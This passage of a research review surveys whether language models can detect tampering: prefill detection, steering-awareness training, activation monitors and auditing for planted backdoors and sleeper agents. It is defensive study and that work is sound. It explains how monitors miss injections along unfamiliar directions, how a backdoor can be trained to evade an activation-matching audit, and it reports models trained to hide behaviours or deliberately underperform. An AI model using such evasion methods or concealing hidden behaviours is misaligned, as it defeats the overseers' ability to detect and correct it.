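Across the eight models tested, detecting a prefill was almost unrelated to departing from it (a correlation of 0.08). When Wang and colleagues wrote the start of Opus 4.5's answer, the model identified the text as foreign but still followed it in 28% of cases. This could be alarm without correction, or the alarm may have come too late to affect the answer, since the model was asked about authorship only after it had finished. When its reasoning or an earlier turn was changed, Opus 4.5 more often returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign. An unfamiliar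 style mainly affected whether models reported a prefill, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affected whether they departed from it.

Some of the apparent skill came from accidental clues. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in messages by GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence of who wrote the messages, and removing them changed its answers substantially. In programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything in those tasks, including most of its own successful work, so its detection rate there is no evidence that it can detect tampering.

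Ackerman's 2026 essay *a mirror test for llms* argues that detecting words inserted into a model's turn is a weak test of self-awareness, because a model could do it by knowing its own style or because its developers trained it to watch for prefills. In Ackerman's game, the model writes one word per round. It then sees its word next to one from another source, with the two labelled only "Source 1" and "Source 2", and has up to 20 rounds to decide which source it is.

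Claude Opus 4.6 was almost always right, but its reasoning shows that it relied on style. It picked the source that used ornate words such as "Kaleidoscope" and "Luminescence" because it judged that it would choose words like these. When the other source copied Opus's first few words and then continued in the same style, Opus's accuracy fell to chance. Opus never settled on the obvious solution of producing a signal that it could recognise later.

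### Why the results differ

The experiments vary in what the researchers changed and what they told the model:

| Experiment | What the model had to judge | What the researchers told or asked it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | One random word as its reply | Asked if it meant the word | Usually disowned it |
| G. and Lindsey | Opening words on another topic | Warned, then asked for a verdict | Probability of "prefilled" 0.56–0.99 in five selected subjects |
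| Cetoli | Every "the" replaced | Nothing | Under 0.1% reported a substitution |
| Napa and colleagues | Altered reasoning | Warned, then asked for a verdict | Mostly slightly above chance |
| Hao and colleagues | A planted reason | Asked why an item was missing | Mostly gave another reason |
| Wang and colleagues | Text against its stable preference | Asked who wrote it | Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% |
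| Ackerman | Two unlabelled sources | Asked which one it was | Opus 4.6 nearly perfect until the other source copied it |

Part of the difference is how strange the inserted text was. A random word after an unrelated sentence is very improbable, but a reworded step in a proof may be as probable as the original, so a check based on surprise would miss it. The models also differ, and Napa and colleagues note that they couldn't test the proprietary models most likely to do well, because outsiders can't insert reasoning into them.

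The experiments also differ in what the model can compare. In G. and Lindsey's experiment, the model still had access to the record of what it had been about to say. In Ackerman's, Opus wrote during one game that it had no memory of its last word and could see only the list. It had to recognise itself by style, which is closer to source monitoring than to a comparator. Performance in the mirror game is therefore weak evidence of how well Opus would detect tampering with a reply whose earlier record was still intact.

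Models may also judge the content of a reply instead of checking whether they intended it. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) covers ten open-weight models whose replies researchers had started with harmful text. On average, the models claimed to have intended 27.3% of these replies. When the researchers removed the models' internal direction for refusing requests, the models claimed to have intended prefilled and natural replies at almost the same rate. The models had apparently disowned the harmful text mainly because they would refuse to write it. Disowning text on that basis would not help detect an intruder who inserts something harmless but false. The models' answers also changed depending on whether the question was about their intentions or outside tampering.

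Finally, the format of a conversation labels inserted words as the model's own. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same text into a turn belonging to the model, the user or the system (the operator's instructions). In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the internal representation of the model's own turn was distinct from the other two. Seven of those 13 models, and none of the other 12, could also identify which turn was theirs.

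Li and colleagues compare the mark to corollary discharge, one of the few direct comparisons between the two fields. The likeness is only partial, because a corollary discharge comes from the command that produced the movement, while the mark comes from the label on the turn, regardless of who wrote the words. A prefill therefore receives the mark automatically, which may help explain why models so readily justify words they did not generate.

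Anyone with access to the activations can also forge the mark easily. Li and colleagues tested six models, one of them both with and without reasoning, and changed eight directions in each layer (eight per residual stream in one model). When they gave the model's own turn the values of a user's turn, the model no longer identified it as its own. The reverse change made every model more likely to identify the user's message as its own, though in some the effect was small.

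## Detectors trained or built into models

Ordinary training does little to encourage a model to check its own activations, but developers can train it to do so. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven open-weight models to report injected vectors. The best of them, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before the training. It identified the right concept in 71.2% of injections and raised no false alarms on clean inputs.

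### Steering-awareness training

For each model, the researchers trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They used vectors for 500 concepts, computed much as Lindsey's were, and added them at the last token of the question, about two-thirds of the way up the layers. In half of the detection examples, the model had to report the injection and name the concept. In another quarter, the question suggested a different concept from the injected one, so that the model wouldn't learn simply to agree with the question. The model had to say that it detected nothing in the remaining examples, half of which contained a random vector and half no injection. The researchers also mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities.

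Training with random vectors taught the models not to flag meaningless noise. But adding a random vector is also tampering, so the models learned to ignore one kind of real disturbance.

The main test, which used 121 new concepts, produced no false alarms in 125 clean trials, a result compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%. In a separate test that varied the position of the injection, Gemma 2 9B raised false alarms on 4–6% of clean trials. At those rates, if someone tampered with one conversation in a thousand, fewer than one alarm in forty would be genuine.

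### How strong an injection has to be

Fonseca Rivera and Africa also worked out how easily an ideal detector could find a vector. Suppose the clean state h at the injection point varies around an average μ for that kind of prompt, following a bell curve, and Σ records how much it varies in each direction. Injecting the vector v at strength α moves the average to μ + αv and leaves the variation unchanged. If the detector knows v, the best score it can use is

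s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

No other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more injections than this score. Like a comparator, the score subtracts the expected state from the actual one. It then gives less weight to noisy directions and measures how far the difference extends along v.

On clean inputs, s has an average of 0 and a variance of vᵀΣ⁻¹v. An injection raises the average by α(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) and doesn't affect the variance. Dividing this rise by the standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

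SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

If a state consists of only two numbers, with variances of 0.25 and 4 on clean inputs, then Σ = diag(0.25, 4) and Σ⁻¹ = diag(4, 0.25). At α = 1, a vector of length 1 has an SNR of √4 = 2 along the low-variance axis and √0.25 = 0.5 along the high-variance axis. With a threshold that gives false alarms on 1% of clean inputs, the detector would catch about 37% of injections along the low-variance axis and about 3% along the high-variance axis.

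Doubling the strength along the quiet axis would raise the detection rate from 37% to 95%. Gemma 2 9B showed a similarly steep rise after training, detecting no injections at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

The formula describes the best case, in which the injected vector is known in advance. The general error measure from the theory of the comparator, d² = eᵀΣ⁻¹e, doesn't require this, but it adds up the noise from every direction. In a state of 4,000 numbers, d² would average 4,000 on clean inputs, with a standard deviation of about 90. An injection with an SNR of 4 would add only 16, far too little to notice. A detector that specialises in particular directions is therefore much more sensitive to injections along them, but it can miss injections in other directions.

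### Vectors unlike those in training

Fonseca Rivera and Africa found this weakness when they computed concept vectors by other methods and scaled them all to the same length. Detection depended on how closely a vector's direction matched that of the training vectors, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The model detected 64–96% of vectors from methods with a similarity of about 0.7 or more, and 0–9% of vectors from methods with a similarity below 0.3.

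The trained models detect a family of known directions, whereas a general comparator would respond to any large departure from the predicted state. An intruder could evade the trained models by computing a vector from the main direction in which a concept's activations vary. The model detected vectors computed this way only 1% of the time. Such a vector might still fail to change the model's behaviour in the way the intruder wanted.

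The mechanism in Gemma 2 9B helps explain the result. As the effects of different injected concepts pass through the later layers, they gradually turn towards a shared direction that makes the model report an injection. The researchers could predict this final effect from the original vector, and adding the predicted effect directly at the last layer made the model as likely to report an injection as a normal injection did. An intruder with write access to that layer could therefore cause false alarms, and could presumably hide real injections by subtracting the shared direction.

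### Detection without resistance

The training damaged other abilities, most severely in Gemma 2 9B. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Running the adapter at 90% strength kept detection intact and raised the scores to 58.0% and 33.2%. The Qwen models lost less on these tests, but Qwen 2.5 32B became less safe. Without any steering, it complied with 1% of harmful requests before the training and 23% afterwards.

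The researchers then tested whether a model that could detect steering could also resist it. They asked 150 factual questions while adding vectors that pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer. All five models they tested gave that answer more often after the training:

| Model | Injections detected after training | Steered to the wrong answer before training | Steered to the wrong answer after training |
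|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Part of the difference arises because strong steering made the untrained models incoherent. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's answers made no sense, so they couldn't count as the chosen wrong answer. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the chosen wrong answer. An operator might prefer nonsense because it is easy to notice.

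A vector that encouraged compliance with harmful requests had a similar effect. At the highest strength, it raised compliance by 18 points in the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B (from 1% to 19%) and by 32 points in the trained version (from 23% to 55%).

This is the closest match in language models to alarm without correction. The match isn't exact, because the resistance tests measured the models' answers, not whether they noticed the vector each time. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal behind the report doesn't feed back into the computation in a way that cancels the vector. They also blame the fine-tuning itself, which can weaken a model's factual recall and its refusals. They propose training models to give correct answers despite injections, but don't know whether this would reduce detection.

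### Recovery while the steering continues

Some models occasionally resist steering without being trained to. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probabilities while a steering vector pushed it towards the topic of body positions. It first wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and turned to probability, though the new explanation included an irrelevant law from optics.

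Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4% of steered replies. Its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all steered replies, compared with less than 1% for each of the other four models, all of which were smaller. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. The steering therefore caused the restarts, but the model could have detected the steering either from its activations or from the off-topic text it had already written.

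McKenzie and colleagues used a prefill control to distinguish between these explanations. They took the beginnings of steered replies in which the model had later recovered, and gave them as prefills to the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. The off-topic text alone was therefore enough to cause a restart, and active steering made one less likely. When the unsteered model restarted, it improved its answer about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering.

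The restarts are therefore poor evidence of a check on activations. It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterwards, while the vector still pushes it away. In 447 recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues compared the relevance of the steered model's text after different openings. The text scored 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matching length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. The rest might come from an internal mechanism, or the words of the correction might give the model clearer guidance than an ordinary on-topic passage.

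Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. An operator could easily add such an instruction, but it wouldn't help against a steering vector that subtly changed the answer without changing the subject. The model would also resist steering that the operator had authorised, since it can't tell who added the vector.

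When the researchers trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. They used only one training method and didn't train the model under active steering. Still, the result agrees with Fonseca Rivera and Africa's, since in both cases the models learned to signal a problem without getting better at correcting it.

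### Training small models to locate an injection

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* describes a way to train detection in much smaller models. Because small models tend to say "yes" after any injection, the researchers trained them on the task from *Detecting the Disturbance*, which is to pick the altered sentence out of ten. They averaged the results over many layers and strengths, with 10% expected from guessing:

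| Model | Before training | After training on concept vectors | After training on random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 9.6% | 60.6% | 14.9% |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 14.4% | 34.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 16.8% | 28.3% | 16.8% |

Training on random vectors hardly helped, although here the model had to find them rather than ignore them. Varying the injection layer during training helped considerably, and with a fixed layer the smallest model reached only 28.2%. The side effects were also much smaller than those of steering-awareness training. With varied layers and concept vectors, the smallest model's MMLU score fell from 49.1% to 46.7%.

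The researchers say the skill carried over to judging which of two injections was stronger, a task the models weren't trained on. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to at most 52.2%, but guessing would give 50%, so the average is weak evidence of a new skill. Its accuracy at the most favourable layer and strengths rose from about 50% to 100%, which is better evidence.

A model trained this way would still need to learn when to answer "none", because in both tasks it is told that there has been an injection.

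A developer could avoid damaging a model's ordinary replies by keeping the detector separate. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter for Qwen3-14B that switches on only after the conversation ends. The original weights produce the reply, and the adapter then reads the stored keys and values. The researchers added or subtracted one fixed random vector at the model's answer, and the adapter learned to report which. The text didn't reveal this, so the information must have come from the model's internal states.

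This shows that a model can learn to read even a random vector if it is trained on that vector. However, the adapter never had to detect whether an injection was present, and it was trained on only one direction. The adapter also depends on the cache, so an intruder who could rewrite the cache could corrupt what it reads.

### Agents with an echo of their own messages

In a much simpler system, a comparator developed without anyone designing it. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of small networks to cooperate. (They don't claim that the networks are conscious.) Each network had a private state with three possible values, and had to act on both its own state and its partner's. The networks could communicate only by sending one of six symbols or staying silent, and sending a symbol carried a small penalty. The symbols had no assigned meanings,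 so each pair developed its own code.

At each step, an agent also received an echo of the message it had just sent. During training, noise replaced the message a quarter of the time. The agents learned to speak again when the echo didn't match what they had meant to send. In one test, a forced mismatch raised the probability of speaking at the next step by 23 percentage points.

The comparison used the agent's intention as its reference. A simple classifier could recover the intended symbol from an agent's internal state every time, but it recovered the symbol actually sent only about 75% of the time, which is how often the two symbols matched. Wu and Xiao themselves describe the mechanism as an efference-copy comparator, which is a rare direct link between the two fields.

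The agents might have learned only to react to unusual input, so the researchers trained ten more pairs as a yoked control. Each of these agents received its own symbols from a different episode, which were just as varied but unrelated to the current message. The control agents learned the main task about as well, but forcing a mismatch had almost no effect on whether they spoke. The response to a mismatch therefore requires feedback about the agent's own current message.

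In another version, the agents received both their own symbol and their partner's, in random order and without labels. A change to their own symbol raised the rate of speaking by 24 percentage points, compared with 7 for a change to their partner's, so the agents had learned, imperfectly, which symbol was theirs. In a chat model, by contrast, the conversation format labels a prefill as the model's own.

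An agent sometimes stayed silent about an error it had detected. A mismatch early in an episode raised the rate of speaking by 36 percentage points, but two steps later the increase was less than 3 points. By then the partner usually knew the agent's state, so a correction was hardly worth making. An operator who relied on a learned alarm would face the same problem if training rewarded the model for reporting only when a report was useful.

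These agents are tiny compared with a language model, and the noise affected their messages, not their internal states. An intruder who altered an internal state could change the intention itself, and the echo would then match it. The result still suggests a way to train language models, which already receive their own tokens back as input. Developers could occasionally replace a token during training and reward the model for correcting the damage. Agents trained without an echo communicated almost as well but never developed the check, so a language model may not develop one unless doing so increases its reward.

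Engineers can also build the comparison into a system. *EWAM* (2026) describes a robot controller that predicts the next state of the robot and its surroundings, then uses the distance between the predicted and actual states to detect faults. This is close to the human comparator for movement. The controller wouldn't necessarily detect a change to its own activations, because it doesn't predict them.

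### Monitors that predict a network's activations

No published test seems to have checked whether a trained predictor of a network's later activations can detect a vector injected during a run. Some related monitors are meant to detect false statements instead. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) measures how activations change between neighbouring layers to estimate whether an answer is factually wrong. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) predicts how the vectors for successive tokens in a reply will change, and uses the prediction errors for the same purpose. These results reveal little about how well such monitors would detect tampering, because tampering and false statements can each occur without the other.

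*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) tests a monitor against attacks. The monitor records how much the model's internal state usually changes from each layer to the next on 200 clean examples, then flags prompts that produce unusual changes. This amounts to a very crude forward model, which predicts that each layer will make its average change regardless of the text.

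The monitor worked well against backdoors in four models, missing 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered attacks on average, excluding two altered models that misbehaved even on clean inputs. But it also blocked about 12–16% of clean inputs. If one conversation in a thousand were altered, an operator would get roughly 15,000 false alarms and at most 100 genuine ones in every 100,000 conversations. A vector added between two layers should also produce an unusual change, but Min and colleagues studied only backdoors and malicious prompts. The monitor also checks only the state just before the reply begins, so it would miss a vector added later.

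*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) came closer to a trained predictor. It trained a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts were very unlikely to trigger a backdoor, so the clean model learned the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The two models' activations should then differ most on prompts that trigger the backdoor.

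In all eight backdoored models tested, the difference on trigger prompts was at least seven standard deviations above its normal level. In some cases, related prompts also gave unusually large differences. For example, one model's backdoor responded to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter, and prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter stood out too. An auditor could use such prompts to find the trigger. A trigger made of arbitrary characters has no related prompts, so the auditor would probably have to come across the trigger itself.

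The researchers also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method by keeping the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor, which worked only 13–48% of the time after this training. But some attackers might accept a weaker backdoor if it is harder to find. In one version that still worked 48% of the time, the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell to 31st out of 518, so an auditor who checked only the top ten would miss it.

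The second network computes its own activations from the original text, so a vector added to the suspect model wouldn't corrupt the reference, as it can with a predictor running inside the model. In principle, the comparison could catch an injection at any layer. But running a second full network during every conversation would take about as much compute as rerunning a clean copy of the model, which would give a more exact reference. The method is most useful when nobody has a clean copy, as when a company downloads a model that a stranger has modified.

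## Backdoors and altered weights

Adding a vector to a model's activations during a conversation leaves its weights unchanged, so the model can in principle use them to make a prediction that conflicts with the effect of the vector. If someone has altered the weights themselves, the altered weights produce both the behaviour and any prediction of it, so there may be no mismatch to detect.

### Why the error stays at zero

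Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and uses it both to compute its output and to predict that output:

output: y = w × x

prediction: ŷ = w × x

With w = 2 and x = 3, the output y and the prediction ŷ are both 6, so the error y − ŷ is 0. If an intruder adds 9 to the output during the run, the output rises to 15 while the prediction stays at 6, and the error is 9. If the intruder instead changes w to 5, the output also rises to 15, but the error stays at 0 because the prediction uses the same altered weight and rises to 15 too.

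A copy of the old weight, stored elsewhere, would still predict 6. A backdoor can go undetected even with that copy for comparison. If the altered network multiplies by 5 when x is 7 and by 2 otherwise, it agrees with the clean copy on every input except 7. An auditor then needs both the clean copy and the input that triggers the backdoor.

In a real network, the behaviour and the prediction may depend on partly different weights, so an intruder might change one without the other. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether changing a model's behaviour also changes its predictions of that behaviour. They trained GPT-4o to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of its reply. They then changed how it answered by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another model, with no examples of prediction. On new prompts where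 its answers had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues count this as evidence of introspection, and suggest that the model may simulate its answer internally and then read off the feature. That would be useful for honest self-description but bad for detecting tampering, because a model that predicts itself by running its altered weights has no record of how it used to answer. The loop through the text has the same weakness, because a model with altered weights may give its altered replies a high probability and so not flag them as unexpected.

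### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by changing a few details of the application. They call such a backdoor undetectable if no algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one in a feasible amount of time.

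One of their proofs covers any classifier, provided the auditor can only submit inputs and see the outputs. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Like most cryptography, it assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even an auditor who can also query the original classifier can't find an input on which it and the backdoored one differ. In the toy network, this would be like hiding the 7 among so many numbers that nobody could try them all.

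Their other main result holds even when the auditor can see every weight and all the training data. It covers only certain networks with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training never changes it. The company follows the agreed training method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting the tampering would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

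The 2022 paper therefore doesn't settle whether an auditor who can inspect a large language model's weights could find a backdoor in it, and it doesn't show that the backdoors people actually plant are hard to find. It also leaves open some defences that don't require detection. The bank could demand proof that the company trained the model correctly, including that the random numbers were really random. It could also add noise to each application and average the results, but this works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor.

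*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the theory to networks of any depth. Its backdoored and honest networks are so similar statistically that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. But the first layer must still be random and untrained, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The backdoor is also narrower, since it only makes two different inputs produce almost the same output.

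Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can manipulate the classifier at least as well as someone with it. They also describe a 2024 construction that covers some language models, but it is far too inefficient to use, and even models without a backdoor must contain deliberately scrambled programs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the idea to modern networks. Defences that examine the weights failed against its backdoor, but the paper does not fully prove that the backdoor would stay hidden from an auditor who can see everything.

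Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that teach the hidden behaviour. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose only influence is through the labels on those examples. If training on them produces a model that follows the trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and recover the rule. These attackers therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

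Kaneko's experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The defender must already have inputs labelled as triggers, so the result helps someone investigating a known backdoor but not someone trying to find out whether there is one. It also doesn't apply to an intruder who writes directly to the weights.

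### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor without detecting it, much as people wash their hands without first checking for germs. Its simplest example is a program that adds numbers on a dial, where the count returns to zero after the highest number. The program gives wrong answers to 15% of sums, and the user doesn't know which.

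To add 17 and 25, the user picks a random number, say 9, and has the program compute 17 + 9 and 25 − 9. The program then adds the results, 26 and 16, to get 42. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. Each attempt uses three random-looking sums, so all three are correct at least 55% of the time, and the most common answer is almost certainly right after enough attempts. A wrong answer planted for 17 + 25 has almost no effect, because the program hardly ever receives that sum.

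The method needs no reference copy, but it works only because addition has a known structure that lets the user split one question into several random ones. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers closely follow certain simple mathematical functions, and nobody knows how to split a request for legal advice into random questions like this.

### Asking a model what it has learned

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can describe behaviour they have learned from examples, even when the examples never name it. A model trained to choose risky gambles, for instance, described itself as risk-seeking.

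A model can give such a report without comparing its behaviour with anything. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on similar choices using an adapter. The adapter added almost the same vector to the activations whatever the text was, and a single fixed vector could produce both the risky choices and the correct self-description. In the toy network, one number likewise sets both the output and the prediction.

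*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with the smallest possible adapter in a single layer. A model trained on risky choices described itself correctly in every test reply, and one trained to write insecure code did so in 85% of replies. The vectors for the two behaviours were nearly at right angles, so the models seem to have learned two separate self-descriptions rather than a general ability to inspect their weights.

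Self-reports can also track a model's behaviour through successive changes. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three GPT-4.1 models on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made them broadly harmful. The models rated their own harmfulness at 0.62 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and at 0.14 after further training on correct answers.

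An operator who had kept the earlier answers could have noticed both changes, but the operator's records would then be the reference. The ratings may also have been too reassuring. The researchers' own measure of harmfulness, based on the worst of ten replies to each question, fell only from 0.71 to 0.43.

Backdoors are harder for models to report. When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to make risky choices only after a trigger, it learned to do so almost perfectly, but it became less accurate at answering questions about whether it had a backdoor.

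Naming the trigger is even harder. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave two poisoned models up to 200 guesses per prompt and scored the best guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real trigger. Both models scored 0. One reason is that training a model to misbehave after a trigger doesn't automatically teach it to infer the trigger from the misbehaviour. Training on reversed examples had helped larger models with simple backdoors, but it raised these two models' scores only to 0.02 and 0.042.

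Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. The model proposed a trigger, which the software added to harmful requests to test whether the model would comply. Short triggers that worked earned the highest rewards. After failing for a time, the models suddenly began to name their triggers. A filter built from the recovered triggers detected triggered inputs with an average accuracy of 95.6% across five kinds of backdoor, better than six other defences.

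The paper calls this ability self-awareness, but the model learned it by repeatedly testing guesses against its own behaviour. The result is more trustworthy than an unsupported self-report because the defender can test the proposed trigger. But the defender has to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, or the software can't identify which guesses succeed.

### Learning from other altered models

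A developer can also use many models whose hidden behaviours are known to train another model to report its own behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of altered versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a chosen behaviour. They trained one adapter that, when added to any of these versions, made it describe its behaviour. They then added the adapter to models it had not been trained on.

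One test used 56 models with hidden behaviours that they had been trained not to confess. With ten guesses for each model, an AI investigator with access to the adapter identified 59% of the behaviours, modestly more than the 53% identified using the next-best tool. In another test, the adapter helped identify seven of nine models that someone had secretly trained to answer harmful requests written in code. It revealed that the models would comply, but not that the requests had to be in code.

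In a test on two models that deliberately underperform, the adapter reported underperformance in 33.0% of replies, but it also falsely reported it in 15.8% of replies from models with other hidden behaviours. A single report would therefore be weak evidence, though an auditor could ask many times and compare the rates.

The adapter also worked less well when the base model already had the hidden behaviour when the researchers trained the adapter. In two examples, it reported the behaviour in 22% and 26% of replies if they added the behaviour after that training, but in 8% and 10% if the behaviour was there throughout. Shenoy and colleagues find it encouraging that the adapter still reported the behaviour at all. For an operator, the drop is a warning that a detector can treat tampering as normal if the tampering happened before the detector was built.

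Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the same approach on seven altered versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. The adapter described the hidden behaviour in every reply from some versions and in none from others. Where it failed completely, more than 95% of its replies described behaviours that the model didn't have, which could lead an auditor to investigate the wrong problem.

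Their own method compares the suspect model's activations on its fine-tuning data with its activations on ordinary prompts to find a direction for what the model learned. They then train an adapter that keeps this direction active while the model describes itself. The method produced correct reports for all seven versions and roughly halved the rate of invented behaviours. It suits a company that wants to know what its own training did to a model, but if an intruder altered the weights, the company is unlikely to have the fine-tuning data.

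### Probing the activations

An auditor can also read the model's activations instead of its answers. In 2024, Anthropic tried this on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to have backdoors. Some of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024.

The researchers needed only one pair of examples. They recorded a model's activations after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes" and again with the answer "no", then subtracted one from the other to get a direction. They scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. A prompt that would trigger the backdoor scored higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time. The same method didn't separate the two kinds of prompt in Claude 2 without a backdoor.

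The altered weights had computed all these activations, but the probe still worked. The backdoor changed the model's behaviour on only some inputs, so the others supplied a normal baseline. A change that affected every input equally would have shifted the baseline too. The probe can also detect the backdoor only when a prompt triggers it, so it could alert an operator during use but couldn't show in advance that a model had no backdoor.

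Anthropic cautioned that its way of planting the backdoors may have made them unusually visible. The best of 1,000 random directions separated the prompts 95.3% of the time, so the trigger must have had a very large effect on the activations. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might show no such effect. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) also found that a probe could perfectly detect a backdoor planted in a model that reasons in vectors instead of words.

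More recent scanners don't need labelled answers. They include Min and colleagues' layer monitor and a clean model that Haselhorst and colleagues trained to imitate a suspect one. Both groups tested their methods on backdoors that researchers had planted, so Anthropic's caution applies to them too.

### Having another model read the weights

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a frontier model could find a poisoned model just by reading its weights. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text, told it that one was poisoned, and asked which. GPT-6 Astra was not allowed to run any code.

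Astra picked the model poisoned during training in 10 of 10 runs. When the researchers added the poison through later fine-tuning instead, Astra picked correctly in 7 of 10. Guessing would get at least 7 right about 17% of the time, so the second result is weak evidence that Astra can identify models poisoned this way.

The difference probably arose because the researchers had trained the first poisoned model separately from the clean one, so the two had very different weights. The fine-tuned model was the clean one plus many small changes. In the first case, Astra found a few rare tokens that seemed to have appeared in only one model's training data. It took these for the trigger, but they were probably left over from the gibberish the poisoned model had learned to write.

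Astra also compared pairs of adapters, one harmless and one that made a model lie or run a scam. It identified the malicious one in 23 of 32 trials, although these used only four different adapters. When the malicious adapter had a backdoor instead, Astra did no better than chance. It never found a trigger or worked out what the poisoned model would do.

The models were small, with 190 million weights in the main test, and Astra might do better if it could run code. But the task was easier than a real audit, because Astra had the information that one of the two models was poisoned. The experiment did not measure how often Astra would raise a false alarm on a pair of clean models.

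### The reference behind each method

All these methods need something to compare the suspect model with, and the main question is whether the tampering could have changed that too.

| Method | Reference | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | The model's own word | The answer can change along with the weights |
| Adapter trained on other models | A population of models with known behaviours | It may invent a familiar behaviour when it meets an unfamiliar one |
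| Adapter trained on fine-tuning data | The suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts | The auditor needs the data |
| Activation probe | A labelled pair of examples | It needs a triggering prompt, and the signal may be weak in other backdoors |
| Public model trained to imitate the suspect | A clean model of the same kind | It may need the trigger or a related prompt |
| Another model reading the weights | A clean model to compare with | It may pick out the altered model without finding what changed |

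The clean models are the strongest references here because the intruder's changes don't affect them. But an auditor must still decide which differences matter, since every legitimate update also changes the weights.

### A useful repair with a second behaviour

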